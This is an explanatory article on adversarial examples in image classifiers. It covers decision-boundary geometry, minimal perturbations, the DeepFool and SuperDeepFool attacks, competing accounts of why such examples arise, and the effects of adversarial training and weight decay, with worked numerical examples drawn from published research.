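# What it means when a small perturbation pushes an input across a classifier's class boundary

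## Three ways to read a changed label

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "ostrich". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled pictures. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered by a small amount so that the classifier returns a different label.

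Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered that deep networks have this weakness. They took photographs that AlexNet, a prominent image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and computed a small change to the pixels of each. AlexNet labelled the altered photographs "ostrich", although a person can hardly tell them from the originals. In an example from a blog post, *Breaking Neural Nets with Adversarial Examples* (2018), a later network, Inception, labelled a photograph "school bus" with 95% confidence, then "ostrich" with over 98% after a barely visible change. Other networks often mislabel the altered pictures too, even if they have a different design or were trained on different pictures, so a quirk in one network's weights cannot fully explain the errors.

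For the school bus, "ostrich" is plainly wrong. Other cases are harder, and sorting them out takes some geometry.

### Regions, boundaries and distances

A classifier with C classes computes C class scores, f₁(x), …, f_C(x), for an input x and returns the class with the highest score. Each input is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, contains colour pictures of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so its input space has 3,072 dimensions. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) describes the classifier as partitioning this space into regions with a constant label. The decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score. A boundary crossing is a perturbation (a change added to the input) together with the label change it causes.

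Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with a norm. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. Two perturbations with nearly the same L2 norm can have very different L-infinity norms. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.74 and an L-infinity norm of 0.03. Switching three values from 0 to 1 gives an L2 norm of 1.73 and an L-infinity norm of 1. The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest norm that an attacker may use.

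Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, show this for a score that is a weighted sum of the pixels. Under an L-infinity limit of ε, the worst perturbation moves every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. If there are n pixels and the average absolute value of the weights is m, the score shifts by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though ε stays the same.

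An untargeted attack looks for any change of label. A targeted attack requires a particular new label, as with the ostriches. Some attacks fix a budget and search within it for the most damaging perturbation, while others look for the smallest perturbation that works at all. That smallest one is the minimal adversarial perturbation, and for an untargeted attack in the L2 norm its size is

$$\Delta(x) = \min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \text{label}(x+r) \neq \text{label}(x).$$

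This is the distance from x to the decision boundary. Nothing in the formula refers to what the picture shows.

### Correct label, faulty model or hidden evidence

The new label may be correct, because the perturbation has changed what the picture shows. This can happen even with small budgets. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, show a CIFAR-10 "horse" that people no longer call a horse after an attack within the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. CIFAR-10 pictures are so small and coarse that shifting each pixel value by 3% of its range can change an outline.

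The more common view has been that the model is at fault. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such classifiers to a "Potemkin village" because they work well on naturally occurring pictures but fail on inputs that rarely or never occur. They also argued that the label should stay the same when the change is very small. Digital pictures often store each value in 8 bits, which discards any difference below 1/255 of the brightness range. If the classes are well separated, a classifier should not treat two pictures differently when they differ by less than the file format can record. The argument is strong for their demonstration on GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, where the budget of 0.007 matched the smallest bit of the encoding. It is weaker at 8/255, which is eight times the smallest difference that 8 bits can record.

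In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed instead that a perturbation may add a faint pattern that accompanies the new class in ordinary photographs. A network can learn such patterns because standard training rewards it for using anything that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Ilyas and colleagues call these faint patterns non-robust features because a small perturbation can reverse their correlation with the label. On this view, the network has responded to statistically valid evidence, and the label looks absurd only because people cannot see that evidence.

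This explanation does not have to cover every crossing. Replying later to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, found both kinds of adversarial example in the same standard networks. They checked whether a perturbation computed for one network also shifted the outputs of four others that differed only in their random starting weights. At small perturbation budgets, a sizeable share of the successful perturbations hardly changed the other four networks' outputs, which suggests a flaw specific to the attacked network. At larger budgets, most of them did shift the other outputs, as one would expect if the perturbation had altered a pattern that all five networks had learned from the data.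 They caution that there is probably no sharp line between the two kinds.

### Who decides what the right label is

To say whether a crossing is right or wrong, you need a reference label, meaning a label from a judge independent of the model. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) uses this label to define adversarial perturbations. A perturbation within the budget is adversarial only if the model and the judge agreed on the original input, the judge's label stays the same after the perturbation, and the model's label changes.

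Many papers use looser tests. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in circulation by what they compare with the model's label for the perturbed input:

- the model's label for the original input (prediction change);
- the true label of the original input (corrupted instance);
- the true label of the perturbed input (error region).

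All three tests agree if the model was right on the original input and no permitted perturbation changes the true label. Otherwise they can disagree sharply. A classifier that is correct on every possible input has an empty error region, so no attack can succeed under the error-region test. But its label still changes wherever the true label changes, and under the prediction-change test each of those correct answers counts as a successful attack.

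The error-region test is the one that checks whether the classifier's label is right or wrong, but it is the hardest to apply because, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, nobody has labels for the perturbed inputs. Benchmarks therefore tend to report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that keep their original label after the strongest attack tried within the budget. This measure assumes that the original label is still right.

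There are four cases, depending on whether the model's label changes and whether the reference label does. In the examples below, people decide the reference label. Two of the examples use a digit from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), which turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels.

| | Reference label stays | Reference label changes |
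|---|---|---|
| Model's label stays | Stable answer: someone adds faint random noise to a photograph of a bus, and both people and the network keep "school bus" | Missed change: people read the altered 3 as a 5, and the network keeps "3" |
| Model's label changes | Model defect: people still see a school bus, and the network answers "ostrich" | Correct relabelling: people read the altered 3 as a 5, and so does the network |

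Random noise belongs in the top left cell because its positive and negative changes mostly cancel in a weighted sum, whereas an attacker's changes all push the sum in the same direction. Tramèr and colleagues call the missed change an invariance adversarial example. It is easy to overlook because the model's label stays the same, and it would count as a success in a test of robust accuracy.

In the bottom right cell, the network's new label is correct only if it matches the one people would now give. People stopped accepting "horse" for the CIFAR-10 picture, but if they now see a deer and the network answers "frog", both labels have changed and the network is still wrong.

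### When people and statistics disagree

If human judgment is the standard, a crossing that depends on evidence people can't see is a model defect, just like one that depends on a meaningless quirk. Another possible standard is the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible rule for the data distribution. For each input, it returns the most probable class given everything in that input, whether or not people can see it.

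Suggala and colleagues treat the two judges as the same for many tasks, because people supplied the labels. Under that assumption, they prove that if training can choose among all possible functions, minimising ordinary error plus any multiple of adversarial error yields a Bayes-optimal classifier, so accuracy and robustness do not conflict. If the human judge is not Bayes-optimal, reducing ordinary error moves the classifier towards the best statistical rule, while reducing adversarial error moves it towards the human judge, and the result depends on the weight given to each.

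The best rule and a person can disagree about a label. Suppose a collection of pet photographs is half cats and half dogs, and most of the cat pictures come from one camera whose sensor leaves a faint grain. In one picture, the animal's shape favours "dog" by 20 to 1 and the grain favours "cat" by 50 to 1. If the two clues are independent within each class, the combined odds are 50 to 20 for "cat", a probability of about 71%. The best rule therefore labels the picture "cat", while a person, who sees only the shape, says "dog". If the grain favoured "cat" by only 5 to 1, the odds would be 20 to 5 for "dog", and the two would agree. The grain is valid evidence for "cat" in both cases, but only the stronger evidence changes the best rule's label, so finding real evidence for the new class in a perturbation does not show that the best rule would switch.

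The grain predicts "cat" because of how people took the photographs. An attacker who adds the grain to a picture of a dog breaks that connection, so the rule that was best for the original photographs is no longer best for the attacker's pictures.

The best rule may also leave a perturbed image without a label, because the data distribution doesn't determine labels for inputs that have zero probability. Tramèr and colleagues point out that people agree on labels for many images that the distribution never produces, and perturbed images may well be among them. Human judgement has limits too, since some images are too garbled to label and observers differ. Tramèr and colleagues counted a digit as changed only when more than 70% of their human labellers agreed on the same new label.

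### A true account of the model

In every boundary crossing, a particular change to the pixels changes the model's label, whatever anyone thinks of the new label. It is easy to confuse this fact about the model with the claim that the new label fits the picture, which requires a reference label.

The claim about the model is useful for explaining its decisions. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that shows what would have had to differ for the model to decide otherwise. The altered bus accurately explains the answer "ostrich" in this way, even though there is no ostrich in the photograph. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues count minimal perturbations among the tools for finding out what networks learn. Such an explanation can be accurate even if the perturbation looks like noise to a person. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods that force explanations to look sensible to people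 can hide patterns the network relies on.

### Weight decay, Lipschitz constants and adversarial training

How often a crossing makes sense to people may depend on how the network was trained. A standard network is trained for accuracy on clean data, with no strong constraint on its sensitivity to the input. A regularised network has such a constraint, for instance strong weight decay or a limit on its Lipschitz constant.

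Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss, typically λ times the sum of the squared weights. Smaller weights make the scores change less when the input changes, but shrinking the weights does not by itself move the decision boundary. If a linear classifier's weights and constant terms all shrink by the same factor, every score shrinks by that factor too, so classes that tied on an input still tie. Weight decay can increase the distance to the boundary only by changing the weights relative to one another. In simple classifiers of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that stronger decay forced the attacker to use larger perturbations. Weight decay can also hinder training. When Goodfellow and colleagues penalised the absolute size of the first-layer weights in a deeper digit network, training error stayed above 5% even with a coefficient of 0.0025.

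The Lipschitz constant of a network is the smallest number L for which

$$\|f(x) - f(x')\|_2 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs. It caps how fast the scores can change, and it yields a guarantee. If the top score at x leads the runner-up by a margin m, no perturbation with an L2 norm below m/(√2·L) can change the label. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the safe distance is about 0.35. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives an upper bound on L for the whole network. A small bound rules out nearby crossings, whereas a large one proves nothing either way, because the true constant may be much lower.

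Adversarial training puts the attack into the training process. In the form that Bartoldson and colleagues use, it looks for network weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right],$$

where L now stands for the loss, y is the label of the clean picture and ε is 8/255. The inner maximum is the most damaging perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, so training approximates it, commonly with ten small steps that each increase the loss, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed picture. In an early version with a one-step attack on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. On CIFAR-10 the problem has proved harder: the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues kept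 74% accuracy under a strong set of attacks, while the best accuracy on clean pictures is close to 100%.

The objective applies the clean picture's label y to every point within the budget. Suggala and colleagues object that it therefore penalises a classifier for changing its answer at any of those points, even where the true label has changed too.

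## How the nearest boundary is found and what lies beyond it

The distance from a picture to the decision boundary is easy to define but hard to compute, because a deep network's boundary has no simple formula. For a linear classifier the calculation takes only a few lines, and a widely used attack on deep networks repeats this calculation.

### The exact answer for a linear classifier

Take two classes and a single score f(x) = w·x + b. The classifier returns one class where the score is positive and the other where it is negative, so the boundary is the set of points with f(x) = 0. Adding a perturbation r changes the score by w·r, and r reaches the boundary when w·r = −f(x). For a given length, r changes the score most when it points along w or directly against it, and the change is then ‖w‖ times that length. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary therefore has length |f(x)|/‖w‖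 and is

$$r = -\frac{w \cdot x + b}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

With w = (3, 4), b = −10 and x = (4, 2), the score is 12 + 8 − 10 = 10 and ‖w‖ is 5. The distance to the boundary is 10/5 = 2, and the smallest perturbation that reaches it is r = −(10/25)(3, 4) = (−1.2, −1.6). The perturbed point is (2.8, 0.4), where the score is 8.4 + 1.6 − 10 = 0.

With more than two classes, each rival class has its own boundary with the current class. The distance to that boundary is the gap between the two classes' scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The nearest boundary may therefore belong to a class other than the runner-up, the class with the second-highest score. For example, if the runner-up trails by 1 and the weight difference has length 1, its boundary is at distance 1, but a third class that trails by 2 with a weight difference of length 4 has a boundary at distance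 0.5.

### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, extended this calculation to deep networks. Close to any given input, a network's scores behave almost like linear functions whose weights are the gradients (the rates at which each score changes with each pixel). The attack uses that approximation one step at a time:

1. At the current point, compute every class score and its gradient.
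2. Treat the scores as linear, and work out the distance to the boundary with each rival class.
3. Move straight to the nearest of these approximate boundaries.
4. If the network still returns the original label, repeat from the new point.

The perturbation is the sum of the steps. Because the procedure often ends exactly on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the sum by 1.02 to push the image across. On GoogLeNet, the average perturbation had an L2 norm 0.19% that of the image. The figure for the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues was 4.7%, about 25 times as large, although the L2 comparison puts that method at a disadvantage because it is designed for the L-infinity norm. Relying on the one-step method would therefore have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

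DeepFool can miss the true minimum too. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that it is greedy, meaning that each step is the best one for the current approximation, but the total perturbation isn't guaranteed to be the smallest. For example, let the score be f(u, v) = 1 − u − v² and start at (0, 0). The gradient there is (−1, 0), so DeepFool moves to (1, 0), where the score is 0, and returns a distance of 1. But the boundary curves around the starting point, and the boundary point (0.5, 0.71) is only 0.87 away. The v² term contributes nothing to the gradient at the start, so DeepFool never moves in the v direction.

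The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary ends on it and meets it at a right angle. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues checked DeepFool's perturbations for both properties on CIFAR-10. Many went past the boundary, still changing the label after being shortened by nearly a tenth, and many met it at a slant. Their attack, SuperDeepFool, runs DeepFool until the label changes, keeps only the part of the perturbation that is perpendicular to the boundary at that point, and repeats. This cut the median perturbation length from 0.15 to 0.10 and raised the average number of gradient computations from 14 to 32. Even SuperDeepFool can't guarantee the nearest boundary point, because a point can pass both checks without being the nearest, as (1, 0) does in the example above. The distance any attack reports is therefore an upper limit on the true distance.

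### Ties and confident crossings

A minimal perturbation moves a picture to the boundary, where two labels tie for the highest score. Networks usually convert scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which gives equal scores equal probabilities, so in a ten-class network each of the tied labels has a probability between 10% and 50%. DeepFool lengthens the perturbation by a further 2%, which puts the new label only slightly ahead.

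In the linear example, suppose the probability of the original class is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), the two-class version of softmax. It falls from 99.995% at the start to 50% after the perturbation r. After 1.02r the new class leads with 55%, and after 1.5r, which has length 3 compared with 2 for r, it has 99.3%. Confidence also depends on how steep the scores are. Making w and b both ten times larger leaves the boundary in place but raises the new class's probability after 1.02r from 55% to 88%, so a confident crossing may be only slightly further from the original picture than an uncertain one.

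The difference matters when judging whether a new label is right. If the reference label comes from the best possible rule for the data, two classes are equally probable at that rule's boundary. Neither label is clearly correct there, so we shouldn't expect a picture at the boundary to look like a good example of the new class. Inception labelled the school bus "ostrich" with over 98% confidence, which is well past a tie, so a person who sees no ostrich in the picture has a much stronger objection.

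The distance a perturbation pushes an input past the boundary also affects whether it works on other pictures. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, call this distance the destabilisation margin. They analysed a linear classifier with two classes of points, each scattered within a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. If the points are spread evenly and n = 3,072, the dimension of CIFAR-10, their theorem implies that a perturbation that pushes one point 0.1 past the boundary has at least a 96% chance of pushing a second random point of the same class across too. Real picture classes are not evenly filled balls, so the 96% figure illustrates the mechanism but is little guide to how any particular network behaves.

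### Why random noise seldom finds the boundary

A boundary can be very close in one direction and remote in almost all others. In n dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 1/√n of its length along any fixed line. For CIFAR-10 that is about 1/55, so random noise has to be roughly 55 times as long as the minimal perturbation before it typically moves a picture that far towards a given flat boundary. Sutton and colleagues prove that if the boundary is flat and lies at distance ε, a random perturbation from a ball of radius δ crosses it with a probability of at most

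$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

They tested this prediction on networks trained to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart. An attack succeeded on about 90% of test pictures. For each of those pictures they drew 2,000 random perturbations of up to two, five or ten times the length of the successful attack. At least one of the 2,000 changed the label for 0.17% of the pictures when the limit was twice the attack's length, 2.6% when it was five times and 41% when it was ten times. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, perturbations of up to ten times the attack's length changed the label for only 2.5% of the susceptible pictures with one network and 1.4% with another.

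The 41% is far more than a flat boundary would produce. At ten times the distance, the formula gives a probability of about one in ten million per draw, or one in 5,000 across all 2,000 draws. Either the boundaries of these networks bend or multiply at that range, or the attack overestimated the distance to the nearest one. In either case, a network can pass thousands of noise tests and still have a boundary very close by. Sutton and colleagues found that adding even large noise to the training pictures hardly reduced the success of attacks, while accuracy dropped a lot.

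Higher resolution seems to make attacks easier. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same high-resolution pictures to a range of sizes, which varied the number of pixels but kept the content the same. Attacks on pictures with more pixels needed less distortion to reach a given success rate. Forcing the network to return a particular label took only slightly more distortion than forcing any change of label, and the difference narrowed as resolution grew.

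Several theorists argued that high-dimensional geometry makes adversarial examples inevitable for any classifier. Their proofs assume that each class spreads fairly smoothly through the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes violate this assumption, because the share of the space they occupy shrinks exponentially as resolution rises. They leave open whether adversarial examples result from the geometry and the data or from the design of the networks.

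### Fifty directions around each picture

Adversarial examples would be rare if the boundary came close to an input in only one direction. Szegedy and colleagues originally thought of them as rare pockets in the input space. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, using 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, all of which the networks labelled correctly. They compared a standard ResNet-50, a common image network, with an adversarially trained copy, and repeated many of the measurements on a larger network, WideResNet-70.

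For each picture, they first searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to the first, then for the shortest one at right angles to both, and so on up to 50 directions. To explore the space between these directions, they drew 100 random mixtures of them and located the boundary along each mixture by repeatedly halving the interval that contained it.

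The standard network's boundary was still close along the tenth direction. Perturbations of L2 norm 0.25 cut its accuracy from 95% to 2% along the first direction and to 10% along the tenth. Larger perturbations, of norm 1, affected the adversarially trained network much less, cutting its accuracy from 91% to 36% along the first direction and to 74% along the tenth. In both networks, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. It usually also changed smoothly across mixtures of these directions, but occasionally the boundary was much farther away along a mixture than along any of the original directions.

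These results are strong evidence against isolated pockets, though the boundary may be somewhat less smooth than they suggest. Paiton and colleagues left out boundary points that would have required pixel values below black or above white, which in the worst case left only 40% of the sampled directions for the standard network. The omitted points are probably among the more distant ones.

For 50 of the pictures, they also measured the principal curvatures at the boundary points in the first ten directions. These curvatures describe how strongly the boundary bends along each of a set of perpendicular directions. At every point, the boundary bent towards the picture in some directions and away from it in others. It was more curved between a picture and its adversarial examples than between two test pictures, and more curved within the attack directions than within random ones. Adversarial training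 flattened it in all these places, and the training method affected curvature much more than the network's design or accuracy did.

### Which classes lie nearby

Paiton and colleagues report that the perturbations become visible at around the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network and only beyond the 50th for the standard one. Crossing the adversarially trained network's boundary also seemed to require more meaningful changes. In pictures of boats that it relabelled as cars, the perturbations had added shapes like wheels. A perturbation's appearance does not depend on its length alone. One with a norm of 1.12 made a ship look like a car at first glance, while a horse still clearly looked like a horse after one with a norm of 1.2. These are the researchers' own impressions, which they did not test on other observers.

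They also recorded which new labels appeared in the 50 directions and calculated the entropy of those labels. Entropy is zero if every crossing leads to the same class and highest if the crossings are spread evenly over all nine other classes.

| Original class | ResNet-50, standard | ResNet-50, adversarially trained | WideResNet-70, standard | WideResNet-70, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
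| Airplane | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Car | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Dog | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Frog | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| Horse | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Truck | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.79 |

In the ResNet-50, entropy rose after adversarial training for eight of the ten classes and fell for birds and ships. Paiton and colleagues conclude that the classes near a picture became less closely related to it in meaning. This seems surprising given the wheels, because if adversarial training makes a network respond to more sensible features, one might expect the class nearest a picture of a cat to be dogs, not trucks.

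However, the two findings concern different things. A network may have a wide variety of neighbouring classes but return each one only when the right features appear. For example, it might relabel a boat as a car only after someone has drawn wheels on it. Boats and cars are not closely related, but wheels are a sensible reason to answer "car". A standard network might relabel most cats as dogs, a closely related class, without any change that a person would recognise as doglike. The new label is more likely to be correct for the boat with wheels than for the cat.

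The entropy result is also weaker than it looks. Entropy measures how widely the new labels are spread, not whether they are related to the old one. The adversarially trained network's 50 directions also reach farther from the picture, so the comparison is between neighbourhoods of different sizes. In the WideResNet-70, entropy rose for only six of the ten classes. It fell from 1.53 to 1.41 for cats, which had one of the largest increases in the ResNet-50. The average increase over all ten classes was 0.18 in the ResNet-50 and 0.07 in the WideResNet-70.

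### Close only where the classes differ

Fifty directions is under 2% of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) argue that the close directions are discriminative, meaning that the training classes differ along them. On their account, a network builds boundaries only along such directions and becomes nearly insensitive to changes in all the rest.

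They first tried this on artificial data with 100 dimensions, where one direction carried the label and the other 99 contained only noise. They trained a deep network on the data, then attacked it with a version of DeepFool that could move only within chosen directions. The median distance to the boundary was 2.5 along the informative direction and 12.4 when the attack could use any combination of the other 99. Within a random set of three directions it was 27.9, so measurements along random directions give little idea of which directions lead to a nearby boundary.

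Nobody knows all the discriminative directions in real photographs, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues changed the photographs instead. They split each picture into spatial frequencies, from broad areas of light and shade (low) to fine detail (high). Networks trained on ImageNet and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had close boundaries at low frequencies and distant ones at high frequencies. They then swapped the low and high frequencies in every picture and trained new networks. The pattern of distances reversed, though not perfectly. The network design was the same, so the difference must have come from the data.

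In CIFAR-10 networks, the boundary was about equally close at all frequencies. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the fine detail from the training pictures, the boundary moved farther away in the high-frequency directions, but accuracy on unfiltered test pictures fell by only about three percentage points. A network trained on unfiltered pictures labelled only 27% of the filtered pictures correctly, so it had come to depend on fine detail that it largely did not need.

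Adversarial training had a similar effect. The perturbations used in training on CIFAR-10 were almost entirely low-frequency, but the boundary receded most at high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues suggest that small shifts in the training pictures obscure some discriminative features, so the network stops using them. They also took a trained network, replaced just 100 of its training pictures with DeepFool examples that kept their original labels, and trained it a little further. The boundary moved far back around those 100 pictures but changed much less around the others.

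This evidence favours the view that perturbations exploit real patterns in the data. Still, real evidence for the new class may not be enough to make the new label right, as with the camera grain in the cat and dog photographs.

### On and off the data manifold

Another explanation, the off-manifold account, is that adversarial examples lie outside the data manifold, the thin region of the input space that natural pictures occupy. Almost every possible arrangement of pixels looks like static, whereas on the manifold a few quantities such as position, size and lighting account for most of the variation. The network had no training pictures in the places off the manifold where adversarial examples lie. One version of this account adds that the boundary is tilted so that it passes very near the data.

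Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested the account on pictures they had generated themselves, so they knew the manifold exactly. They took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them at random. For each adversarial example, they searched for the closest picture that the same letter in the same font could produce, and it was almost always the original. The perturbation had moved the picture almost at right angles to the manifold, and no shift or rotation of the letter accounted for any of the change. A rougher test on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, gave the same result.

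This result need not contradict Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, because a perturbation that moves away from the data can still follow a feature of the data. Stutz and colleagues held the letter and the font fixed in their search, and a direction at right angles to every way of drawing a particular A may still lead towards the Bs. In the artificial data of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, points of one class vary only in the 99 noise directions, and the remaining direction, at right angles to them all, leads to the other class.

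Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the manifold. Instead of changing pixels, they changed the latent code, a short list of numbers from which a generator produces a picture:

$$\max_{\zeta}\; L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\, y\big) \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta.$$

Here z is the code of the original picture, dec is the generator, L is the loss and η, set to 0.3, limits the change to the code. For the letters, they used the true generator. For EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, they trained a separate generative network for each class. These examples were harder to find than ordinary ones, and the changes made visual sense. For example, an 8 lost its tail and a pullover lost its collar.

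Stutz and colleagues count a perturbed picture as an on-manifold adversarial example only if its original class is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. This excludes correct relabellings, so every such example is an error that the best possible classifier would not make. In practice they relied on class-specific generators to keep the label the same. That is safe for the artificial letters, but a learned generator can go wrong, and they concede that some of its pictures, such as an oddly shaped A, fall outside the true manifold. The distribution sets no label for those pictures, so only people can judge whether the classifier's new label is right.

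Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 pictures. With more data, ordinary test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, which suggests that these attacks find the same mistakes a network makes on new pictures. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed, except in adversarially trained networks. On the artificial letters, those networks needed roughly one and a half to two times as much data to match the accuracy of standard training, because they had to learn to resist seemingly random noise patterns as well as to recognise the letters.

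## Boundary tilt and the effect of weight decay

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) introduced the idea of a tilted boundary that passes very near the data, as an alternative to the explanation Goodfellow and colleagues had given two years earlier. Weight decay is a possible remedy because it can reduce the tilt. In simple classifiers, this affects both the distance to the boundary and what a person sees in a picture that has crossed it.

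### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues traced adversarial examples to the weighted sums that classifiers compute. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε can shift such a sum by up to εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. If ε is 0.1 and m is 0.05, the shift is 3.9 for an MNIST digit with 784 pixels and 200 for a picture with 40,000. Goodfellow's group called this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in pictures, because the sum responds to whatever matches the weights even when other patterns in the picture are much stronger. On this account, any linear classifier with enough inputs can have adversarial examples, and deep networks have them because they behave almost linearly.

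Tanay and Griffin reply that the original score is also a sum over the pixels. If a picture has 50 times as many pixels, and the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the original score also grows about 50 times, so the attacker's shift is no larger in proportion. They tested this with a linear support vector machine (SVM) trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels by interpolation and added slight noise at both sizes. The error rate was 2.7% in both cases. Making the classifier wrong on 99% of the test digits took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, about 0.16 per pixel either way.

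This reply works for interpolated digits because the extra pixels add little new content. If the extra pixels varied independently, their contributions to the original score would partly cancel, while the attacker's changes would still add up. Larger pictures would then be easier to attack. That may be one reason Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who started from real high-resolution pictures, found that attacks needed less distortion as resolution rose.

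Tanay and Griffin also built an image classification problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of each 100 × 100 pixel image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class ignored the left half and gave all the pixels on the right about the same weight. The smallest perturbation that reaches its boundary turns the right half grey, which people also see as halfway between the classes. Doubling this perturbation turns a black half white or a white half black. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension are not enough to produce adversarial examples.

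Their last objection is that the perturbations look different. Those that fool GoogLeNet look like faint, fine-grained noise, while those that fool a linear classifier of 3s and 7s are plainly visible and look roughly like the difference between an average 3 and an average 7. Goodfellow and colleagues had interpreted such a pattern differently, deciding that people would not readily connect it with 3s and 7s.

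### Mirror images

A minimal perturbation ends at a tie, where neither label is clearly right. Tanay and Griffin therefore continue in the same direction for the same distance again, to what they call the mirror image. For a linear classifier with weights w and constant b, let ŵ be the weight vector scaled to length 1, and let d(x) = (w·x + b)/‖w‖ be the distance from x to the boundary, with a plus or minus sign for the side. The mirror image is

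$$x_m = x - 2\,d(x)\,\hat{w}.$$

The classifier assigns the mirror image to the new class as confidently as it assigned the original to the old one. In the earlier example with w = (3, 4), b = −10 and x = (4, 2), the score was 10 and the distance to the boundary was 2. The mirror image is (1.6, −1.2), and its score is −10.

According to Tanay and Griffin, a linear classifier is free of adversarial examples only if the mirror images of each class belong to the other class. The black and white half-pictures meet this strict condition because each mirror image is a genuine picture of the opposite class, so the classifier is right to change the label when an image crosses the boundary. Real classes of pictures are unlikely to meet it. An average 3 may have a mirror image that looks like an average 7, but the mirror image of a particular slanted 3 will probably be a shape that nobody would write.

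### How tilt brings the boundary closer

The nearest-centroid classifier, a useful baseline, averages the training pictures of each class and assigns a new picture to the class with the closer average, or centroid. Its boundary is perpendicular to the line between the two centroids. Another linear classifier's boundary may be tilted at an angle to this one. Tanay and Griffin (2018) show in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* that this angle alone determines the average distance from the training pictures to the tilted boundary.

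Take a training set of n pictures, half from a class with centroid i and half from a class with centroid j. Let y be −1 for the first class and +1 for the second, so that y·d(x) is positive for correctly classified pictures and negative for the rest. Write b′ for b/‖w‖. The average of y·d(x), which they call the adversarial distance, is

$$d_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum y\,d(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\hat{w}\cdot j + b'\right) - \frac{1}{2}\left(\hat{w}\cdot i + b'\right) = \frac{1}{2}\,\hat{w}\cdot(j-i) = \frac{1}{2}\,\|j-i\|\cos\theta.$$

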